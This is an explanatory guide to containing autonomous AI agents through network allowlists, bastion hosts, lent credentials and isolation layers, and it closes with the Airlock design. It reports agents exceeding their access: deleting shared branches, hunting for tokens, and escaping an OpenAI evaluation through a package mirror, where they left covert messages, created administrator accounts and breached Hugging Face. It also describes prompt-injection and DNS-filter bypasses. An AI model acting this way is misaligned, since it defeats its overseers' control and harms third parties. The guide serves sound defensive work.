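# Containing autonomous AI agents: network limits, entry hosts, credentials, start-up rules and power switches

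## What an agent can reach, and why limits must lie outside it

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools that let it take actions as well as answer questions. For example, an agent asked to restart a web server runs the command itself, whereas a chatbot only replies with the command. Companies now let agents write software, update packages and look after servers, often with nobody watching.

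Containment means limiting what an agent can do through its surroundings: which network addresses it can contact, which machines it can log in to, whose keys it can use, when it may run and who can switch it off. Most of the tools for this are older than AI agents. Agents read files, open network connections and start programs, and system administrators have restricted all of these for decades. The new difficulty is that nobody knows in advance which commands an agent will run.

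### From text to commands

A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or contact a server itself; the software around it, called the harness, does that. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes how the harness runs the model in a loop. When an event arrives, such as a user's message or a nightly timer, the harness collects the standing instructions, any saved notes and a description of the available tools, and sends them to the model with the event. If the model's reply contains a tool call, such as a shell command, the harness extracts the command, runs it, adds the output to the list of messages and sends the longer list back to the model. The loop repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the harness reaches a maximum number of steps.

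*How Claude Code works* documents the harness that the AI company Anthropic builds around its Claude models. In its example, a user types "fix the failing tests", and the agent may run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, edit them and run the tests again, though the user specified none of those steps.

Each command an agent issues runs as an ordinary program under a user account. The operating system checks what that account may do, but not whether a person or a model wrote the command. As Anthropic puts it, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." What an agent can do therefore depends heavily on its account and on which network its machine is on. A server inside a company network can usually contact internal systems that a laptop in a café cannot.

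A sandbox limits what an agent can reach by running its commands in a restricted environment, such as a container or virtual machine. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, part of the documentation for the coding agent Codex, explains that the limits cover Codex's own file edits and every program it starts, including package managers and test runners. This matters because installing a package can run code that neither the engineer nor the model has read. Traffic that leaves the sandbox is called egress, and it includes name lookups and package downloads as well as uploads.

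An agent's access to systems beyond its own machine deserves the most care, because its actions there are the hardest to undo. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so a user can restore the earlier version. Anthropic warns that no such copy exists for actions on databases, deployments and other remote systems.

### Three ways to do harm with access already granted

In the simplest case, an agent makes a mistake. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes several entries from the company's internal log of its agents' misbehaviour. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a code repository. The agent deleted branches on the shared remote server, though the user may have meant only the local copies. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name on a computing cluster,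 which could have belonged to a colleague.

The second source of harm is prompt injection, in which someone plants an instruction in material that the agent reads, such as a web page or a repository's README file, and the agent follows it. This can happen because the model receives the user's orders and the material it reads in the same list of messages. Pirch and colleagues found trusted and untrusted text sharing one context in all four agents they examined. The planted instruction can also arrive through a deceived user. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into launching Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine set-up work but included a request to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs of the prompt.

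An agent may also exceed its limits when it meets an obstacle to its task and looks for a way round it. In a mild case from the log, Anthropic describes an agent that hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the persistence that lets long-running models solve difficult problems also gives them more chances to take unwanted actions. OpenAI paused internal access to one such model after failures that its earlier tests had not captured. In one of these, according to IT Brief UK, OpenAI's staff had told the model to report its results only in Slack, the company's chat service, but a public benchmark's instructions called for a submission on GitHub. The model spent about an hour finding a weakness in the restrictions on outside access, then made the submission. Earlier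 models had given up when they were blocked. In a much larger incident the same month, OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal evaluation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

These categories overlap. The GitHub submission resembles a prompt injection without an attacker, since the model followed text it had read instead of an order it had been given. Anthropic classes the deleted branches as overeagerness, which it distinguishes from honest mistakes. It also lists a misaligned model with its own goal as a possible cause, but said in March 2026 that it did not currently see this in practice.

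### Why one set of limits serves all three

An engineer may never learn why an agent uploaded a file, but the reason hardly matters for containment. An agent might leak a file of passwords by accidentally attaching it to a public bug report, following an instruction in a README, or sending it to an outside debugging service to finish its task. In each case the file leaves over an outbound connection, so a firewall that refuses the connection stops the leak. Anthropic makes the same argument about credentials, which can't leak from the sandbox if they never enter it.

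The phishing exercise is the best evidence for this. Anthropic's model-level defences check for actions that depart from what the user wants, but here the user had typed the instruction, so there was nothing anomalous to detect. Anthropic concluded that only a network rule that blocked the upload or a file rule that kept the credentials out of the agent's reach would have stopped the attack.

Defences that rely on judgement do help, but they miss things:

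- **Human approval.** Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of the permission requests they saw, and Anthropic found that people pay less attention as the requests pile up.
- **An automated reviewer.** Anthropic built a classifier, a second model that judges each risky action before it runs. It missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions. With so few cases the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower.
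- **Training against injection.** On one benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5–6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts, according to Anthropic.

These figures are decent for a supervised assistant but much less reassuring for an agent that runs every night while its owner is asleep.

The main argument against hard limits is the work of maintaining them. Anthropic calls sandboxing "high-maintenance" because someone must configure each new capability, and a task that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. This is a serious burden for a general assistant, but a much smaller one for an agent that does the same job every night. Limits also save work elsewhere. Adding a sandbox to Claude Code cut permission requests by 84%, by Anthropic's count. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable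 Codex on Windows*, Wiesen recalls that before the sandbox existed, Windows users had to approve nearly every command or let the agent run with no restrictions. The first option doesn't work for an agent that runs at night, when nobody is there to approve commands.

Limits on reach don't stop an agent from misusing the access it is allowed. For example, an agent with permission to restart a service can restart it forty times in a row. Limits can also have holes, as OpenAI's did in the GitHub case. Both are reasons to keep the permitted access small and to have more than one layer of protection.

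### Why telling the model is not enough

Writing "you have no internet access" in the prompt makes the model less likely to write commands that use the network, but it does not change any route or firewall. If the model writes a download command anyway, the harness runs it, and the download succeeds if a route to the internet exists. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* mentions tests in which the models had been told they were inside simulations while configuration errors left internet routes open.

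Anthropic makes the same distinction in its documentation on permissions, where instructions shape what Claude tries to do and the harness determines what it is allowed to do. Anthropic describes the files in which users write standing instructions for Claude as "context, not enforced configuration". When a conversation grows too long, Claude Code replaces it with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed early instructions may be lost.

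Rules in the harness are firmer, but not enough by themselves. Many match the text of a command, and a differently worded command can often start the same program. Anthropic therefore says that such a rule "isn't a security boundary" and points users to the sandbox. Pirch and colleagues found a related flaw in the four open-source agents they tested, OpenClaw and three others like it. In all four, the code that controlled file access ran with the same privileges as the code that handled incoming text, so an attacker who took over the text-handling code could reach the file-access code. Only one of the four, NemoClaw, filtered network traffic across all of the agent's channels. Pirch and colleagues propose treating the model as operating systems treat every user, as untrusted, and refusing forbidden requests regardless of intent.

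The sentence about internet access still belongs in the prompt if it is true, because it keeps the agent from wasting its run on downloads that will fail.

Three terms from computer security describe the alternative. An enforcement point is the component that permits or refuses a request, such as a firewall or a proxy (a server that relays requests on a program's behalf). Default deny means the enforcement point refuses everything except what appears on an allowlist, the list of permitted destinations or actions. For example, Codex's default sandbox mode on a user's own machine keeps the network off until the user turns it on, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Least privilege is the principle that the list should give each program only the access its task requires. Default deny matters especially with capable models because, as Anthropic observes, they are better at finding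 routes that nobody thought to forbid.

### The maintenance agent

Consider an agent that does routine upkeep for a small engineering team. Each night it reads one code repository, installs the packages that the code depends on, and restarts a service on two internal servers. This maintenance agent has four needs:

1. to read one repository;
2. to fetch packages from a registry, the server that distributes them;
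3. to restart one service on two servers;
4. to call its model, which runs on the provider's computers.

It does not need to change the repository, browse the web, read anyone's email or open a general command session on either server.

Now suppose that the engineer who sets it up is short of time and runs it under her own account. Gumbley and Ryan, in *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain*, point out that developers work with elevated privileges, so that a compromised assistant can move from the developer's machine to production systems, the ones that serve real customers. For the maintenance agent, the difference might look like this:

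| What the job needs | What the engineer's account might allow |
|---|---|
| Read one repository | Change or delete work in every repository she contributes to |
| Fetch packages from one registry | Contact any address on the internet and publish packages in her name |
| Restart one service on two servers | Log in to every server that accepts her key, including the production database, and run anything there |
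| Call its model | Use every password and token saved in her account, for cloud services, chat and email |

Anthropic's log shows that the access in the right-hand column is a risk in practice. Besides the deleted branches, it lists an agent that uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster and another that tried to change the structure of a production database. With only the access in the left-hand column, the deletion and the database changes would have failed. The token could still have leaked, but it would have given anyone who found it only read access to one repository.

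Bringing the maintenance agent down to the left-hand column takes five tasks. Each one limits the damage if the one before it fails.

1. **Limit the network.** If the agent errs, obeys a planted instruction or overreaches, its connections to any address off the allowlist fail.
2. **Control entry.** If the network rules let through a connection they should have refused, the internal servers still accept logins only through a bastion host, a hardened and monitored machine that is the one permitted way in.
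3. **Lend credentials.** If the agent gets past the bastion host, the credential it is using (the password, key or token that grants access) can restart one service and do nothing else.
4. **Set start-up rules.** If the agent misuses that credential, its permission to run expires, and it cannot start again until something outside it agrees.
5. **Keep a power switch.** If the agent keeps running after its permission has expired, a person can cut the power to its machine over a path that the agent cannot touch.

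## Limiting what the agent can reach over the network

Office firewalls mostly block incoming connections and let outgoing ones through, but for an agent, the outgoing ones matter more. Tuttle (2026), in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, points out that a harmful program can steal data without breaking out of its sandbox if the network is open.

The remedy is to block all connections by default and allow only a short list of destinations. Writing the list is fairly easy for a job as regular as the maintenance agent's. It is harder to notice which permitted destinations can forward traffic elsewhere, and OpenAI's controls failed on this point in July 2026.

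### Building the list

The engineer should start by blocking all connections, then run the job. The maintenance agent will fail at its first connection, and the log of refusals will show what it tried to contact. NVIDIA's *What is the best way to enforce least-privilege network access* (2026) describes this approach for OpenShell, its software for sandboxing agents, where an engineer can use the log to extend the list of allowed connections without restarting the sandbox. She should check each refused request before allowing it, because the log records whatever the agent and its packages attempted. For example, a package that reports usage statistics to its maker will appear there beside the registry that the job needs.

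She should also test that "refuse everything" actually blocks all traffic. Tuttle mentions that a sandbox can fail when an empty allowlist lets all traffic through. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* documents another failure, in which agent jobs run with no network restrictions if the sandbox software cannot start. GitLab logs a warning, but the job runs anyway unless an administrator has chosen the setting that makes it fail. She can catch both faults by requesting an address that is not on the list at the start of each run, and abandoning the run if anything answers.

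Each entry should be as narrow as the filter allows. A web request specifies a host, a port (the number that identifies a service on that host), a method such as GET (fetch) or POST (submit), and a path such as `/team/app`. An entry that specifies only the host is often too broad, because it permits traffic to everyone who uses that host. For example, GitLab offers an optional list of about 170 recommended domains for package downloads and development tools. It includes `gist.github.com`, where any GitHub user can publish text, and `*.s3.amazonaws.com`, where any Amazon customer can rent storage. GitLab warns that these destinations could be used to leak data, and it leaves the list off by default.

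Rules about methods and paths are harder to enforce than rules about hosts because most web traffic is encrypted. A filter can usually read the host name from the unencrypted start of a connection, as Tuttle explains of the sandbox sold by the cloud company Vercel. To see the method and path, it has to decrypt the request, check it and encrypt it again. This works only if the programs in the sandbox trust a certificate that the filter supplies, and some reject it. The extra work is justified for a code server, where a single host may hold all of the company's repositories.

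According to NVIDIA, OpenShell also checks which program is making a connection, and allows it only if one policy entry names both the program and the destination. The package installer can therefore contact the package server while a download tool cannot. But a script can get around this check by starting Git and letting Git make the connection. And if the installer is a Python program, the filter may identify only the Python interpreter, so every other Python script would get the same access.

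Name lookups need to be limited too. Before a program contacts a host by name, it asks a resolver, a server in the domain name system (DNS), for the host's numerical address. If the resolver does not have the address, it passes the query to other servers, possibly including one run by the name's owner. Queries and answers are both text, so lookups can carry data in and out even when the firewall blocks every other connection.

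Some products leave DNS lookups open on purpose. The Hacker News' *AI Flaws in Amazon Bedrock, LangSmith, and SGLang Enable Data Exfiltration* (2026) reports that the security company BeyondTrust found outside lookups still working in an Amazon service for running agents' code, in a mode configured for "no network access". Amazon called this intended behaviour. It told customers who need complete isolation to use a different network mode, and recommended a DNS firewall to filter lookups. For an agent with a short allowlist, the safest resolver holds a fixed table of the permitted names and forwards no queries.

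### The maintenance agent's list

Here is the whole list, with invented host names. The agent fetches packages from an internal mirror, a server that keeps copies of packages from the public registry. It reaches the two internal servers only through the bastion host, so they are not on the list.

| Program | Destination | Port | Permitted requests | Upload cap per night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | `model-api.example` | 443 | POST to the one path that returns model replies | 20 MB |
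| Git | `code.internal.example` | 443 | GET `/team/app.git/info/refs`; POST `/team/app.git/git-upload-pack` | 1 MB |
| Package installer | `packages.internal.example` | 443 | GET under `/approved/` | 1 MB |
| SSH client (remote login) | `bastion.internal.example` | 22 | Login connections; no method or path to check | 100 KB |
| Any of these four | The internal resolver, by numerical address | 53 | Lookups of the four names above | 100 KB |

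The filter refuses and logs everything else.

Git sends a POST request even when it only reads, so a rule that allowed only GET would break the job. The list instead uses the path to separate reading from writing. It allows `git-upload-pack`, which despite its name sends the repository's contents to the reader, and omits `git-receive-pack`, which receives changes. A rule that allowed all requests to the code server would have permitted both.

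The SSH row is the weakest. SSH encrypts the whole session and has no methods or paths, so the network filter can confirm that the agent is connecting to the bastion host but can't see what the agent requests. The bastion host has to restrict those requests itself.

The first row applies only to the harness, so the agent's shell commands cannot contact the model provider directly. If they could, a script could upload a file to an account that an attacker had opened with the same provider, and the allowlist would not block it.

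### What a volume cap can stop

A speed limit lets through more data than most people expect. One megabit per second is slow for a server, but it adds up to 450 MB in an hour, enough for the complete source code of many companies. According to OpenAI, agents in the Hugging Face incident pulled a private dataset of 731 MB into the test environment through a relay. At one megabit per second, the transfer would have taken only about 97 minutes.

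It is better to cap the total data transferred, separately for each destination and each direction. The caps in the table are estimates of an ordinary night's traffic plus some room. Calls to the model need the most because the harness resends the whole message list at every step. If a run takes 80 steps and the list grows steadily to 400 KB, the average request is 200 KB and the night's total is 16 MB. A package request takes perhaps a kilobyte, so 300 packages need 0.3 MB. Together the caps allow about 22 MB of uploads, roughly a twentieth of what the speed limit allows in one hour.

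A cap of that size protects a customer database but not a password or a private login key. A login key usually takes less than 4 KB, so at least 250 of them fit in the 1 MB allowed for package requests. The only way to protect the keys is to keep them out of the sandbox.

The log of refused connections is useful for spotting unusual behavior as well as for extending the list of allowed addresses. A nightly job makes much the same connections every night, so someone should check any refusal in the morning. If the agent has tried twenty new addresses, the engineer should check them before the next run.

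### Reach through intermediaries

A firewall rule limits which machines the agent can contact, but not which machines those can contact in turn. For example, when the installer requests a package that the mirror does not hold, many mirrors fetch it from the public registry and pass it back. This is useful, but it lets an agent in a sandbox with no internet access cause a connection to the internet. If a flaw or a careless setting lets the agent choose the address that the mirror fetches from, the agent can reach the whole web.

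The same goes for a cache, a proxy, a resolver that forwards queries, or a chat system that fetches link previews. Any service that connects outward on request is part of the boundary, so the engineer has to limit it as she does the sandbox. For each destination on the list, she should find out where it can connect, whether the agent can influence that, and whether the agent can leave anything on the destination itself for others to read.

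For the maintenance agent, the answers give this graph:

```
                      ONE HOP              TWO HOPS

                 +--> model provider
                 |
                 +--> code server
                 |
  maintenance ---+--> package mirror ----> public registry
  agent          |
                 +--> bastion host ---+--> internal server A
                 |                    |
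                 |                    +--> internal server B
                 |
                 +--> name resolver
```

The agent can reach five destinations in one hop and three more in two, for a total of eight. This count depends on settings that are easy to get wrong. Some model providers run web searches for the model from their own network, so the searches bypass the team's firewall. The count is correct only if the engineer has switched this feature off, the resolver forwards nothing, the code server does not fetch from other sites for read-only accounts, and a firewall limits the mirror to one registry. If the mirror can contact any address, the graph's right-hand column has no limit.

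She can also shorten the column by having a separate job fill the mirror during the day. The mirror then needs no outward connection at night, so only the two servers remain at two hops.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access when they broke into Hugging Face. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, and OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran in isolated containers and installed software from an internal package mirror, so the containers did not need to contact public registries. Many training and testing workloads logged in to the mirror with the same credential.

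| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note on the mirror asking for a file that its task lacks. Other agents find such notes and add their own. |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the mirror. Around this time an internal team notices notes and forbidden internet access. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about network scanning. Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run that is using the mirror as a message board and a route to other systems. On-call staff advise that the run need not stop. |
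| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity makes the mirror unavailable. Responders find that agents have gained administrator access, and take it offline. |
| 6–7 July | OpenAI brings a rebuilt mirror online, and the cyber evaluations resume. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a breach by an unknown attacker. |
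| 19 July | A new alert arrives at 12:03 UTC. Responders begin stopping the runs at 17:37. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach and begins containment, 23 days after the June alert. |

On 9 July, OpenAI's outbound rules blocked an agent's direct attempt to contact the internet, but the agent then got out through the mirror. The rules covered the containers but left the mirror able to connect to outside addresses. If a second firewall had limited the mirror to the package registries, the agents could probably have used the same flaws to reach the registries and not much further.

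The message board is in some ways more troubling because at first it required no flaw. The shared credential let agents write files that other agents could read, so runs that OpenAI had isolated from one another could exchange notes and, later, stolen passwords. A package mirror does not need to accept files from the programs that use it. After the outage, OpenAI removed the shared credential and restricted the kinds of request that agents could make, but agents could still create folders on the rebuilt mirror and wrote messages in the folder names. A filter that allowed only GET requests would have blocked both the file uploads and the folder creation.

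The July repair also shows the limits of patching. OpenAI fixed the flaw it had found but kept the route that the flaw had opened. Less than two days after the rebuilt mirror came up, agents got back on the internet through a previously unknown flaw.

There were plenty of warnings before the breach, as Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and says its incident-response leaders did not grasp the significance of the message board in early July. According to its table of events, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt mirror failed with errors on 6 July, a small sign that a log of refusals would have caught. The first successful attempt came about 35 hours later.

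An agent that restarts a web service is much less likely to attack the infrastructure around it than the models in OpenAI's test. Those models were very capable, and OpenAI was testing them at hacking with the usual safeguards off. It later measured how often a model attacked the surrounding infrastructure during the same test, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the standing instructions and harness of its public product. However, the first attempt to get out through the mirror came from an agent that was filling in a spreadsheet. On 8 May, its task referred to Google Drive files it could not open, and it tried to fetch them through the mirror.

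### The repairs, and how well they held

On 20 July OpenAI blocked all outbound traffic from these containers and removed the mirror from the environment. Responders also disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

To keep the boundary from failing the same way again, OpenAI now bars high-risk workloads from reaching the internet, even indirectly, except through a cached service for jobs that need it. Each of these workloads has two separate layers of network control, one at the sandbox and one at the surrounding cluster, so that one mistake should not open a route out. Further controls are meant to keep workloads and compromised services from changing their own network limits. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that remain reachable, and it monitors permitted connections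 for unusual volumes of data.

OpenAI had a second failure within months, on 20 September 2026. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, the web proxy refused an agent's direct request to a chatbot during a training run, but a gap in the filtering of name lookups then let the agent send questions to an outside chatbot. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the expected automatic stop did not happen and the run continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI then added blocks at two independent layers, either of which would have prevented the access, and restricted lookups to a limited list.

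OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and set teams of agents to attack its own defences, which still allowed some connections for metrics, logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found vulnerabilities "in almost every one of these services", and that these gave limited forms of internet access. This is the best evidence that supporting services should be treated as part of the boundary. For the same reason, the maintenance agent's list has no row for logs. The machine that hosts the sandbox can collect them from outside, so the agent needs no connection to a log server.

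Training resumed on 1 October with no internet access, although the systems are not physically disconnected. OpenAI claimed only that it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors", in a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a pilot review by the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

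Commercial filters have flaws as well. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that on 12 October the security company AIR published a flaw in Vercel Sandbox's domain filter that could let data reach an unapproved server through an approved one. Vercel did not immediately answer Smalley's questions, but AIR's co-founder said Vercel had told his company that it needed time to find a patch. AIR found no sign that anyone had used the flaw, though it could not rule this out. Teams that rely on this filter should check whether Vercel has fixed it and, until they confirm a fix, put a second firewall around anything sensitive.

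### What a strict list costs

An agent with five permitted destinations cannot look up an error message, read a package's release notes or check whether a new version has a known fault. On some nights, the maintenance agent will therefore fail to complete an installation and leave the engineer a note. The restriction is a much greater handicap for an agent that does research or fixes unfamiliar bugs.

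A list that is too strict for the task may also encourage the agent to look for a way round it. The spreadsheet in May is one possible example. Another is the September agent, which began testing its network access after its search tool returned unrelated results. OpenAI names impossible tasks as one cause of the July incident, along with the models' persistence and messages from other agents. Before the first night, the engineer should therefore check that the agent can finish the job using only the destinations on the list, and state in the prompt that stopping and reporting a missing file is an acceptable result.

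Several compromises fall between a short list of allowed sites and the open web. With read-only fetching, the agent asks a separate service for a page, and the service sends only GET requests and returns the text. This prevents the agent from filling in forms or posting comments, but the agent can still leak data by including it in a web address, which the site's owner will see. A stored copy of the web prevents such leaks because requests never reach outside sites, but the copy goes out of date and someone has to maintain it.

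Vercel suggests starting with full internet access to install packages, then locking the sandbox down before untrusted code runs. This works when people trust the packages but not the code that runs afterwards. It is a poor fit for the maintenance agent because installing packages is most of its job and can itself run code that no one has read, so the agent would have full internet access when the risk is greatest. Tuttle describes a tighter version, in which the sandbox can reach only the package registry during a trusted set-up and loses that access before generated code runs.

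A curated mirror, which holds only packages the team has approved, fits better. A separate job scans new versions before adding them. The main drawback is delay. When a package has a security flaw, the flawed version stays in use until the corrected one is approved, so the team needs a quick way to approve urgent fixes.

The team can also require approval for each new domain. GitLab lets an administrator decide whether projects may add to the list of allowed domains or only block more. A nightly job cannot wait for approval, so it is better to refuse the connection, let the agent finish what it can, and leave the request for an engineer to review in the morning. With no job waiting, the engineer can allow one host and one path instead of the whole domain.

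The maintenance agent can manage with the curated mirror and a morning review. If an agent has to browse, it is safer to browse in a second sandbox that has no private files or credentials and passes only text back to the first. A leak from the second sandbox would then reveal little more than the agent's searches. The text could still contain planted instructions, so the first sandbox should keep its short list of allowed destinations.

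## Placing the controls where the agent cannot change them

The maintenance agent's allowlist works only if some program reads it and blocks every connection not on it. If the agent can stop that program or edit the list, the list is no better than an instruction in the prompt. The engineer therefore has to decide where the program runs as well as what it permits.

A control is usually in the right place if it would still hold after the agent gained full control of its own environment. Full control means administrator rights wherever the agent's commands run, enough to replace any software there, including the kernel if the sandbox has its own. The kernel is the core of an operating system, and programs must go through it to open a file or a network connection.

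The maintenance agent will probably never gain that much control, but assuming the worst saves the engineer from guessing how it might happen. OpenAI now tests its own defences this way. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* reports that some of the company's October 2026 tests began with an agent already outside its sandbox and in control of its host machine, to see whether it could still reach the internet.

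### Five places to put a control

| Where the control runs | Does it hold if the agent controls its own environment? | What the agent must still break | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the harness | No | Nothing | Almost none |
| In the same operating system | No, because the agent then controls the kernel | Nothing | Some set-up |
| On the host, outside a virtual machine | Yes | The virtual machine | Start-up time, and memory for a second kernel |
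| In a separate virtual machine | Yes | Its own virtual machine, then the control's | More memory, slower connections and files |
| On separate hardware | Yes | The other device, over the network | Another machine to buy and patch |

Inside the harness, the usual control is a filter on the text of commands. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that IBM researchers carried out, with permission, on two proprietary agent products in 2025. One product let its agent run only approved commands and checked them for forbidden options. But some approved commands could start other programs, so the testers could run whatever they liked on the machine that hosted the agent. The containers behind the harness were also weak. Both could connect to outside servers, and one could read stored copies of other repositories.

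Lists of forbidden commands do no better. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveys 39 papers, including one that tested 1,709 such lists from GitHub. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass. A filter in the harness is still worth having because it catches accidental errors with little overhead.

**In the same operating system.** Linux can restrict which files a program opens and which requests it makes to the kernel, and the program cannot lift these restrictions once they apply. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* describes a draft scale for rating sandboxes, on which a control the program can ignore, such as a proxy setting, scores 1 out of 4 and an irreversible limit in the kernel scores 3. But the agent's programs constantly make requests to that same kernel, and a single serious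 flaw in it could remove every limit at once.

Controls can be placed on the host, the larger machine that runs the agent's virtual machine (VM). A VM behaves like a complete computer with its own kernel. Even if the agent takes over everything inside the VM, a filter on the host is unaffected.

Putting the filter in a second virtual machine (VM) keeps complicated code off the host. With ordinary VMs, this adds only modest protection, because an agent that breaks out onto the host and takes control of it can read and change the second VM's memory. The added protection is substantial only when the hardware blocks the host from accessing that memory.

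A firewall on separate hardware keeps working even if the agent controls the whole machine it runs on. The agent can attack the firewall only over the network, so the firewall should accept settings changes only from a connection the agent's machine cannot use.

A control's settings need as much protection as its program. A firewall in the right place is useless if it loads its rules from a file in the agent's workspace, where the agent can change them. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from NVIDIA's AI Red Team, treats blocking writes to configuration files as mandatory, wherever they are, because those files can name scripts that coding tools often run outside the sandbox. The maintenance agent never needs to edit its own configuration, so the engineer can make those files read-only from outside.

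The maintenance agent's allowlist only partly passes the same test. If the filter runs outside the sandbox, the limits on destinations, paths and volume hold, but the limit on which program may connect does not, because the filter relies on software inside the sandbox to identify the program. An agent with full control of the sandbox could make any script look like the harness and use the harness's route to the model provider. To prevent this, the engineer can run the harness in one sandbox and the agent's commands in another, so that the filter can tell them apart by where the traffic comes from.

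### What each kind of isolation relies on

A **container** is a group of ordinary programs that the kernel allows to see only some of the machine's files and processes. Containers start quickly and use little extra memory, but they all share the host's kernel, so one kernel flaw can be enough to escape. The software that starts containers can also have flaws. Rashidi cites one from 2024, since patched, that let a crafted container reach the host's files. He also describes a benchmark in which capable models could find and exploit known weaknesses deliberately added to containers.

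**gVisor** puts a second kernel between the container and the host's kernel. The second kernel runs as an ordinary program (in "user space") and handles most of the container's requests, so the agent has much less contact with the host's kernel. Programs that make many such requests run more slowly. These include package installers, which write thousands of small files, so the engineer should time a typical night's work before choosing gVisor.

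A **microVM** is a virtual machine stripped down to a few devices. The agent gets its own kernel, and the processor separates the VM's memory from the host's, a feature called hardware virtualisation. The best-known example is Firecracker, which starts in a few hundred milliseconds or less. The agent's remaining target is the small program on the host that imitates the VM's disk and other devices.

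Ordinary VMs imitate many more devices than microVMs do, and each one is a possible way out. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) quotes a test by the security company Trail of Bits in which the model GPT 5.6-Cyber repeatedly broke out of a VM. The tester concluded that an off-the-shelf VM cannot contain an agent with strong hacking skills, and that even a virtual display adds something to attack. A microVM has less to attack, but OpenAI found vulnerabilities in several microVM projects in its October tests, according to Tom's Hardware.

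A **confidential virtual machine** has memory that the host cannot read or change. The processor enforces this, with help from a small layer of trusted firmware. The host still decides when the machine runs and how much memory it gets. Through a process called attestation, the hardware can also produce signed evidence of which software the machine started with, which someone elsewhere can check.

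A confidential VM is useful for containment when it holds the controls and the agent runs outside it. Such a VM protects its contents from the host, whereas containment has to protect everything else from the agent. Putting the agent in a confidential VM therefore adds little by itself, and putting the filter in the same VM leaves the filter exposed to the agent.

There is little evidence on how these four options compare in practice. Rashidi found that researchers almost never test isolation designs against one another on a shared benchmark, so the ranking is currently based mostly on reasoning about what each design exposes.

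### Airlock: the controls in a machine of their own

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Imperial College London and Microsoft, implements this arrangement by running the agent in one confidential VM and its controls in another. The design assumes that the agent may take over its own VM completely, including the kernel, and that the host may be helping the agent.

A run goes as follows:

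1. The user writes two policies, one listing the network destinations the agent may contact and the other listing the files it may read or write. The policies and the real credentials go to the control VM.
2. The trusted firmware checks that each VM is the one the other expects, using a fingerprint of its starting software. It then opens a block of memory that only these two VMs can use, and stops the agent's VM from sharing memory with the host. Nobody can change these settings while the VMs run.
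3. The agent starts. Its VM has no network card or disk of its own, only two virtual devices, one for connections and one for files. The control VM operates both.
4. When the agent tries to open a connection, a small program in its VM passes the request across. The control VM checks the destination and the HTTP method, opens the real connection itself and relays the data. It also adds the real credential to approved requests, in place of a fake one that the agent holds.
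5. File requests cross in the same way, and the control VM checks each one before it touches the disk.
6. The control VM logs the agent's file operations and connections, and sends the log to an outside service that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. A new encrypted web connection does not open until its entry is stored there.

If the agent takes over its own kernel, it can forge the messages in steps 4 and 5, but this gains it nothing because the control VM treats every message as an untrusted request. If it also takes over the control VM, the network rules, file rules and credentials are all lost. The log survives up to that moment, except for the last few seconds of file operations, name lookups and unencrypted web requests.

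An agent that escaped onto the host might also find a network connection that bypasses the control VM. It would still lack the credentials, which never leave that VM, but the possible bypass is a good reason to keep a separate firewall outside the machine.

#### What the prototype cost

Airlock uses the Confidential Compute Architecture, a feature of Arm processors, but Abdollahi and colleagues could not buy a chip that had it. They used an emulator to check that the software worked, then measured its speed on a Radxa development board that imitates the feature in software. The measurements are therefore estimates of Airlock's speed on a chip with the feature. They based their case for Airlock's security on an analysis of the design.

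| Measurement | Without Airlock's method | With it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median round trip for a signal between the two VMs | 38.5 microseconds | 9.9 microseconds | 74% shorter |
| Data rate over a socket | Two programs in one VM | 4.1–13.5 gigabits per second | 51–70% lower |
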